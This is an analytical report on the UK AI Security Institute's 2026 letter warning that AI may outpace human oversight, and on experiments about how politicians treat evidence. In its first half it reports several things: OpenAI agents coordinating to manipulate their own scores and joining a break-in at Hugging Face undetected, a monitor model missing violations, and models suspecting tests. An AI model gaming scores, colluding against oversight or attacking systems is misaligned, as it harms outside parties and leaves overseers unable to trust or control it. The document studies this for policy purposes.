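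Ministers also presented AISI's findings optimistically. The government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, but they could still get around the rules of every system they tested. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, and ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

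Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), a report for the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, describes the Burnham government's approach to AI as laxer than the rest of Europe's.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), gave the warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a four-page document that combined AISI's own test results with figures from the leading companies. Their firmest statement was that nobody has a method for "ensuring that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems",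 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The second statement is about missing evidence, so it does not mean that the techniques will fail. David Parnas made a similar point about missile-defence software in 1985, but he thought nobody could ever supply the evidence, whereas De Zoete and Burnikell wrote only that it does not exist now.

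They also thought that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The table shows their main evidence for this and for the weakness of oversight. It draws on Faisal and a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
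| Work by AI agents that an average OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Half an eight-hour day early in 2026, nearly six eight-hour days later | OpenAI |
| Pace at which models improve | About twice as fast as before | METR, an outside evaluator, using internal company data |
| Known safety violations that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed when checking another model | 19%, or 51% when it could read the other model's written reasoning | AISI |
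| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test | 85% | AISI |

The first two figures show that the companies' researchers are delegating much more work, but are weaker evidence of faster progress. Each company decides what counts as research "led" by AI. Six days of work by agents may also produce much less than six days of work by people, and OpenAI's agents finish only about half of their longer research tasks without help. OpenAI valued its agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares, which shows how heavily it uses the agents but not what they discovered.

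METR tried to measure progress itself, but its study has also attracted criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic commissioned the study, removed the most useful evidence from the published version and was about to sell shares to the public. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to its estimate that AI assistance caused 80 per cent of the speed-up. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but not to conclude that the true effect is zero. Anthropic's competitors report similar changes in how they work.

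AISI also tests, without relying on the companies' claims, whether people can supervise the work they delegate to AI. Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another because people cannot read everything. Given 100 transcripts that each contained a violation, GPT-6.2 Astra would miss 19. It would miss 51 if it could also read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. The 85 per cent figure makes any reassuring test result harder to trust, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use.

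Human review is limited by comparison. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's summary of the letter. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them. If they chose those 50 at random, a dangerous transcript among the 100,000 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being read. Anthropic presumably picks the most worrying ones, which should improve the odds, but only to the extent that the monitors can identify them.

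The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that oversight can fail outside a test. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. Some 700 of them then took part in the break-in. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported it.

De Zoete and Burnikell combined the two trends, forecasting that AI could take over more of its own development and speed it up "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

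This forecast includes no probability. Someone who is "highly uncertain" might put the chance at 5 per cent or at 60 per cent, and those figures could justify very different policies. Burnham could still ask AISI's directors for numbers, as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended after the swine flu programme.

### From "highly uncertain" to a "tipping point"

On 30 November, the day after the letter was dated, Burnham asked AISI to publish it. That afternoon he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees, and read out the directors' main conclusion, including its qualification. He added that AI was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

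Burnham's other statements that day were less careful. The table compares them with the letter and with the *Technical primer*, an explanatory article that the AI Security Institute published alongside the letter. His words come from the hearing and from the Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Subject | AISI | Burnham and his office |
|---|---|---|
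| How close self-improving AI is | It "has come a lot closer in recent months" | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| The part people play | People "still set research priorities" and judge which ideas to pursue | Development may soon "involve little or no human at all" |
| The pace | Progress could "slow down as well as speed up" | Models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected" |
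| Control | "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | AI could improve itself in ways nobody can "guarantee we could control" |
| Confidence in the main conclusion | "highly uncertain" | Burnham read these words to MPs, but the announcement left them out |

Some of these differences are small. AISI was writing about future progress and Burnham about recent progress, so both could be right about the pace. The announcement was also somewhat cautious, saying it "looks like we could be approaching" the moment when AI needs little human help.

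The largest change is in the first row. AISI's conclusion compares two speeds, and oversight that has fallen behind could catch up if development slowed or safety research improved. A tipping point suggests a change that would be hard to reverse, and "is approaching" presents its arrival as a fact. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) then reported that AI "could soon cause significant harm", but did not mention the directors' uncertainty. A reader could by then reasonably have thought that the government's scientists had made a confident prediction.

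American health officials had similarly exaggerated the swine flu warning in 1976. Burnham exaggerated much less, and he had published the letter, so anyone could check his words against it.

Burnham added that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This did not distort the advice, because deciding what ought to happen is a prime minister's job. But he did not explain what should happen if developers cannot meet the demand. His own advisers say that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model does what its developers intend. Taken literally, the demand would prevent companies from building much more capable systems until somebody finds out how.

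### What Britain committed itself to

Burnham proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Finally, the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

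The second and third guardrails could become rules fairly easily. For example, a treaty could give a company 24 hours to report an incident, or require it to let inspectors examine a model before a certain date. The first guardrail is a goal that depends on unsolved research problems, and the fourth would be hard to turn into a test that a company could fail.

The rest of the announcement mixed new plans with money and laws that were already on the way.

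| Measure | What the government had settled | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | AI will be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda | The text, who will sign it, and whether it will bind anyone |
| International standards | AISI will publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December 2026 | Whether companies will have to meet them |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Burnham will chair it | Whether it will restrict any AI development |
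| £500 million from the Budget | It will pay for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils | How much will go to testing |
| Openness by AI companies | Burnham has asked for it and offered AISI's help | What happens to a company that refuses |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and others must report serious attacks within 24 hours | Whether it will cover government services |

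The cyber security bill is the most concrete measure because it creates legal duties and fines. It brings data centres under rules meant to protect them from attack, but those rules do not limit what an AI company can train inside them.

Burnham accepted the warning about the current course of AI, but his announcement did not yet slow or change any existing AI programme. He did not ask companies to delay a model and did not mention the growth zones or the planned increase in public computing power. The new Cabinet committee's purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", which is compatible with the 2025 growth plan.

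One day is too short to judge a government's response, and Britain does not run the programmes that most worry AISI. But the timetable is slow compared with the trend the letter describes. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. At the earlier rate, the tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with about 5.3 times if the length doubles every five months.

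His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further in describing the danger, suggesting that he was worried about the risk of human extinction, according to Lynch (2026) in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. President Trump had called the same idea a hoax in September. The two governments disagreed sharply about the risk, though both relied on voluntary cooperation from the same companies.

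### International principles before a British law

A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The case for this order depends on where the companies are based. Most of the leading developers are American, and their strongest rivals are Chinese. A pause in Britain alone would therefore remove little of the danger, but Britain would lose investment and jobs. Burnham says AI can improve healthcare and drive growth, and his government has reason to fear that companies would take their data centres elsewhere. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, his predecessor's technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work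 on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada.

This argument is much weaker against a law on testing and disclosure, which need not delay anyone for long. Such a law could also fix a known weakness, which is that AISI needs companies' permission to examine their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Britain could require any company that sells AI in the country to give AISI access, and could still negotiate with other governments. The American companies might respond by releasing their models in Britain late or not at all, so ministers would need to judge how much the companies value the British market.

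A British law would also need to cover models that companies have not released. As ai-monitor points out, laboratories use their most capable models internally for months to develop the next generation, while much regulation applies only when a product reaches the market. Britain has the most power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American.

Other critics wanted Burnham to go further and seek international action on superintelligence. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, wrote to him and to the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued for a ban. A ban would at least match the principle that humans must always keep control, because it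 would apply until developers knew how to ensure that control. It would also require the agreement of the United States, which rejects global governance of AI.

Sceptics think the whole subject has received too much attention. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, wrote that fears of all-powerful models escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality". The Hugging Face attack makes it hard to dismiss fears about loss of control in general, since hundreds of agents did something their developer neither intended nor noticed. Higgins's claim is still a fair challenge to the most extreme forecasts, because a break-in that the victim detected is far from a system that nobody can stop. Neither AISI's tests nor the companies' figures can show how likely such a system is.

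### Why Burnham may have listened

Several features of this case may have made the warning easier to accept, but they occurred together, so this case alone cannot show which of them mattered.

AISI is part of the science department and runs its own tests. A prime minister who doubts a campaigner or a company can ask AISI's staff, who have no product to sell, what they saw. AISI also has a much larger budget than the American testing centre. But being inside government can keep experts quiet, as it did in Robodebt, so AISI's position cannot be the whole explanation.

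Its leaders also had unusual access to the prime minister. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Starmer's adviser on AI. De Zoete and Burnikell could write to Burnham directly, without managers shortening or softening what they wrote. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026), however, complained to de Zoete in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

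Publishing the letter made its warning difficult to withdraw or ignore later. But Burnham himself asked for it to be published, so he had probably already decided to act on it. Publication therefore better explains why he may find it hard to change his mind than why he agreed.

Recent cyberattacks had made the danger easier to imagine and gave ministers a reason to take any warning from AISI more seriously. In the week before the letter, an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase could come from better detection. These attacks involved people misusing AI, which is a different problem from AI escaping control.

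Burnham also had little to lose by agreeing. He had been prime minister for only four months, so he could accept the warning without admitting he had ignored earlier ones. Any slowdown would fall mostly on American companies and their investors, whereas Trump had promised growth that depended on them. Britain could even gain influence, because other governments may want AISI's help. A bill that forced Google DeepMind to delay a model, or a decision to cancel a growth zone, would test how far Burnham accepts the warning much better, because Britain would then bear some of the loss.

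## Experiments on how politicians treat evidence, losses and risk

Experimenters can separate influences that occur together in a real case, such as Andy Burnham's response to AISI. They give many politicians the same problem, randomly vary one detail and compare the answers. But the politicians usually lose nothing if they choose badly.

### Money already spent

The psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976. He asked 240 American business students to play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which division received the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw good or bad results and divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million, compared with about $9 million in the other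 groups. Students who had inherited a struggling division gave it less even though its need for research was just as great.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the participants were students spending imaginary money. But in 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined several decades of research on escalation and also found that people put more into a failing course of action when they were responsible for starting it. If ministers and officials behave the same way, a successor should find it easier to stop a programme. Robodebt is mixed evidence for this, because Renée Leon defended the programme to the Ombudsman although she had not started it.

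In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They compared how 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens answered a question about past spending. Everyone read about a government that had lent small businesses $500 million five years earlier, expecting to get it all back. Depending on the version, it had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department now wanted another $100 million for one more year, and projected that this would recover both the new money and the whole shortfall.

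The politicians voted for the extension 84 per cent of the time and the citizens 71 per cent. Politicians voted for it more often in all three countries, although the gap in Israel was only 6 percentage points. Sheffer and Loewen wrote in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that such a bias could help explain why governments continue obsolete infrastructure projects and costly wars.

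The wording of the question, printed in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, makes this conclusion less secure. If the department's projection was right, spending $100 million would bring back $150 million in one version and $300 million in the other, so someone who ignored the earlier loss would vote yes in both. The version with the larger loss also promised the larger gain, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the gain. Support was slightly lower after the larger loss, at 81 per cent of politicians compared with 86 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

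A better test would include a new programme with no past losses, the same $100 million cost and the same projected return of $150 million. If 84 per cent of politicians approved that too, sunk costs would explain none of their support. They may trust officials' projections more than citizens do, or be more used to approving budgets.

Political views explain only a little of the gap between politicians and citizens. Among politicians, 81 per cent of those who disliked government intervention approved the extension, compared with 87 per cent of those who favoured it. Both figures are above the citizens' 71 per cent. The Canadian sample leaned well to the left of the Canadian parliament, but the Belgians, who made up two thirds of the politicians, were more representative and showed a gap of 16 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that politicians approve extensions more readily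 than citizens do, but it provides only weak evidence about why.

### Losses, delay and the existing plan

Sheffer and colleagues gave the politicians three other tasks. One was a version of a classic problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the standard wording, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. The researchers described the results to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths.

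In the second task, politicians chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. In the third, they chose between two economic plans, one with higher growth and a higher deficit. The researchers decided at random which plan to describe as existing policy.

| Measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when they read about lives saved | 41% | 36% |
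| Chose the gamble when they read about deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Average sum for which they would wait two years | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |
| Chose the plan described as existing policy | 67% | 64% |

The disease problem produced the largest effect. Changing the wording nearly doubled the share of politicians who gambled, although only 154 politicians took part in this task. Cancelling a programme after a technical warning often looks like a certain loss, while continuing offers some chance of losing nothing. A minister who sees the choice that way may gamble for the same reason as the politicians in the experiment. An engineer who wants a pause might do better to describe it as a way of saving the programme.

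Of these tasks, the community centre is the closest to a decision about a pause. Politicians wanted about 43 per cent more money to wait another 18 months, or roughly 27 per cent a year. That is a high rate, but citizens demanded about the same. These averages exclude 89 of the 300 politicians, and half the citizens, because their answers were inconsistent. Mentioning an election that would come during the wait raised the politicians' average sum only from $14.0 million to $14.65 million, which could be chance, although Sheffer and Loewen told Good Authority's readers that politicians were especially impatient in that case.

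Two thirds of the politicians chose the plan labelled "existing policy", when about half would have done so if the label had made no difference. Continuing an existing programme may therefore have an advantage over stopping it, even before anyone argues about the burden of proof. Politicians and citizens differed by only 3 points, too little to show that politicians are more attached to existing policy.

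### Evidence that contradicts a belief

Danish city councils decide how far to use private companies for public services, a question that divides left and right. In November 2014 researchers emailed a survey to all 2,445 Danish councillors, and 954 answered. The researchers first asked for their views on public and private provision of services. Later they showed the councillors invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools, and asked which school did better. The councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. There was only one right answer, because 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other.

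When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures for a "public" and a "private" school, or for public and private road maintenance. Of those whose views the figures most strongly supported, 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly, compared with only 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the figures most strongly contradicted. Some groups therefore did worse than chance. About 1,000 Danish citizens later took the same test and showed a similar bias.

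The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help. They gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures on patients' recovery from injuries, and every set favoured the same provider by about 83 per cent to 75. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been chance. With more figures, the share of correct answers rose from 77 to 92 per cent among councillors who already agreed with what the figures showed, but hardly changed among those who disagreed.

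One weakness is that the figures were fictitious and a wrong answer had no consequences. A councillor who knew many good public schools might also have reasonably distrusted a single table that favoured a private school, although councillors were asked to judge only the figures. This explains the last experiment less well, because someone who doubts one table should usually be more persuaded by five that agree.

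These results suggest that an adviser who responds to disbelief with more charts may persuade only the people who already agree. Politicians seem more likely to read evidence correctly on questions that have no party line. The temperature at which a rubber ring stops sealing is such a question, closer to the comparison of schools A and B than to that of public and private schools. But about a quarter of the councillors misread a simple table even when they had no political reason to.

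Christensen and Moynihan tested whether making people justify their evaluation of the figures would reduce bias. It did among Danish voters, but local politicians resisted it. The researchers suspect that this resistance comes from the job of being a politician, not from the kind of person who seeks it. Otherwise, voters with a strong interest in politics should have resisted too, but they were the ones who improved. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they had not designed the experiment to answer that question.

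British ministers are supposed to explain publicly why they depart from scientific advice. If Christensen and Moynihan's result applies to them, having to do so may not help them interpret the advice better, and may just make them better at defending a conclusion they have already reached. But the explanation still lets other people check their reasoning.

### Good news and bad news

Most evidence passes through officials before it reaches a minister. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

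Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They spread their probability over a range of possible effects, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had predicted, with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none, and made a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight, k, that each person gave to the new results:

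new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate).

Someone who expects a gain of 3 percentage points and gives new results a weight of 0.5 will raise that estimate to 4 after seeing a result of 5, and lower it to 2 after a result of 1. In one of the main comparisons, participants gave good news a weight about 0.17 higher than bad news. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which is roughly that gap, the same person would raise the estimate to 4.2 or lower it to 2.2. With these unequal weights, a person who sees equal amounts of good and bad news will gradually become too optimistic.

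Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, although this result was less consistent. After reading six studies, a simulated reader with both biases expected an effect 9 per cent larger than the evidence justified, and the range of effects they thought likely was 31 per cent too narrow.

The policymakers expected more from the programmes than the researchers did, and were more certain of their expectations, despite knowing less about the studies. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in how they treated new evidence, but with only about 84 policymakers they could easily have missed one. Another weakness is that only 55 per cent of the weights they calculated were between 0 and 1, as they should be if people move part of the way towards a new result. When Vivalt and Coville used only the answers in that range, the gap between good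 and bad news shrank to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

Participants did respond to uncertainty when real money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide margins of error for cash payments gave 8.4 percentage points less of the fund to those payments and 5.7 points more to research. Giving more to research is similar to pausing to find out more.

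People also weighted evidence more accurately when they saw how many people a study had covered instead of an equivalent margin of error. An adviser could therefore say, for example, that an estimate depends on only four cold launches.

A safety warning is bad news, so this bias would lead officials to give it too little weight. But the bad news in this experiment was that an aid programme might help fewer children. People may react differently to news that people could die, as health officials did in 1976 when they exaggerated the danger of swine flu.

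### The mayors who changed policy

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found politicians much more open to evidence. It reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors, who control local policy on matters such as primary schools and some taxes.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. They estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then could bid lottery tickets for the results of a real study. The lottery prize was a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth about $36. Officials who received the results generally moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials favoured good news or results that confirmed what they already believed.

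The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers chose 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Another 937 received no invitation. Studies had shown that such letters work, and in Peru a simple version had increased compliance by 10 per cent. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32 per cent of the uninvited group were using reminders, and attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points.

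This experiment is better evidence about behaviour than any of the surveys, because the mayors changed real policies. But the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the use of letters by about 4 points. Some mayors may also have acted because the session reminded them that the letters existed, rather than because of the research.

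Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. A mayor who adopted them did not have to cancel anything, admit a mistake or disappoint a contractor, and could stop sending them the next year if they didn't work. The letters were also expected to raise tax revenue. But a minister who accepted the legal warning about Robodebt would have had to give up most of the expected savings. The mayors also had no rival who would gain if they waited, whereas Truman believed he did.

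The experiment is more relevant to warnings that never reached the person who could act on them, as happened with Robodebt and Challenger. Hjort and colleagues showed that some politicians act on information given to them directly, so passing those warnings on might have changed the outcome.

The Danish and Brazilian results probably differ because the studies covered different subjects. Danish parties disagree about private provision of schools, and the councillors had taken a position on it before they saw any figures. Few politicians have a public commitment to opposing reminder letters. Politicians may therefore handle evidence well until they have committed themselves in public, which is a reason to give technical warnings early.

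### Legislators and AI

Researchers began surveying American officials about AI before the rapid progress of 2026. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023. It cites one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which 690 local officials were asked about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Officials' answers about those products are a poor guide to their views on losing control of a system that can improve itself.

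*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how American state legislators respond to different descriptions of AI, and found that stories about its effects on society were as persuasive as expert information. An event such as the July attack on Hugging Face may therefore influence legislators as much as AISI's test results do. A story can help legislators understand a new danger quickly, but it doesn't show how often that danger occurs.

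Early American policy on AI seemed to have support from both parties. For *How new issues become polarized* (2025), researchers surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey reached fewer than 2 per cent of the country's state legislators, and those who answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in the subject. Given what happened in Denmark, if the parties take opposite sides on AI safety, their members may start to misread test results that they would previously have understood.

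Competition with China has become a standard argument in Congress. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes members of both parties using it to support very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, for example, said the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. Since the argument is used for such different policies, some politicians are probably using it to defend what they already wanted.

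Voters may care less about the AI race with China than politicians assume. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that it could mean giving up America's lead. In a RAND survey a year earlier, 37 per cent had called American leadership in AI "critical". Support for regulation might fall if China moved ahead, but these answers weaken the claim that a president would lose votes by slowing AI development.

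Researchers could test politicians directly by giving legislators the same warning about an AI model, with or without a sentence about China. They could also vary whether the warning came from a company, a campaign group or a government laboratory. The Brazilian mayors heard their evidence at a convention run by an organisation they trusted, with well-known universities behind it. Hjort and colleagues caution that politicians might respond differently to the same findings from another source.

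### From survey answers to cabinet decisions

Nearly all these experiments tested people who answered alone, within minutes and without advisers. Cabinets decide as groups, which can strengthen or weaken individual biases. If seven politicians each had an 84 per cent chance of supporting an extension, as in the loan question, and voted without discussion, a majority would approve it about 98 per cent of the time. But real committees discuss their decisions. One well-informed doubter might persuade the rest, or might stay silent, as Thiokol's engineers did at the end of their call with NASA.

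Higher stakes could also change the result in either direction. A minister deciding on a real programme has more time, better advice and much more reason to get the answer right than someone filling in a survey on a tablet. The minister's career may also depend on the programme, which an experiment can't reproduce. None of the experiments described here had politicians weigh a warning against a foreign rival's progress, the consideration that decided the hydrogen bomb question and that President Trump cites on AI.

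Some of these findings are more likely than others to apply to governments. Describing a choice as a loss had a large effect on both politicians and citizens, so the effect probably does not depend much on the details of the task. The Danish result plausibly applies to governments too, because ministers usually have stronger public commitments than local councillors. Politicians' greater willingness to extend a failing programme is harder to apply, because the loan question did not separate past losses from future gains. Records of what ministers read and said before a decision are better evidence about a real cabinet than any of these averages.
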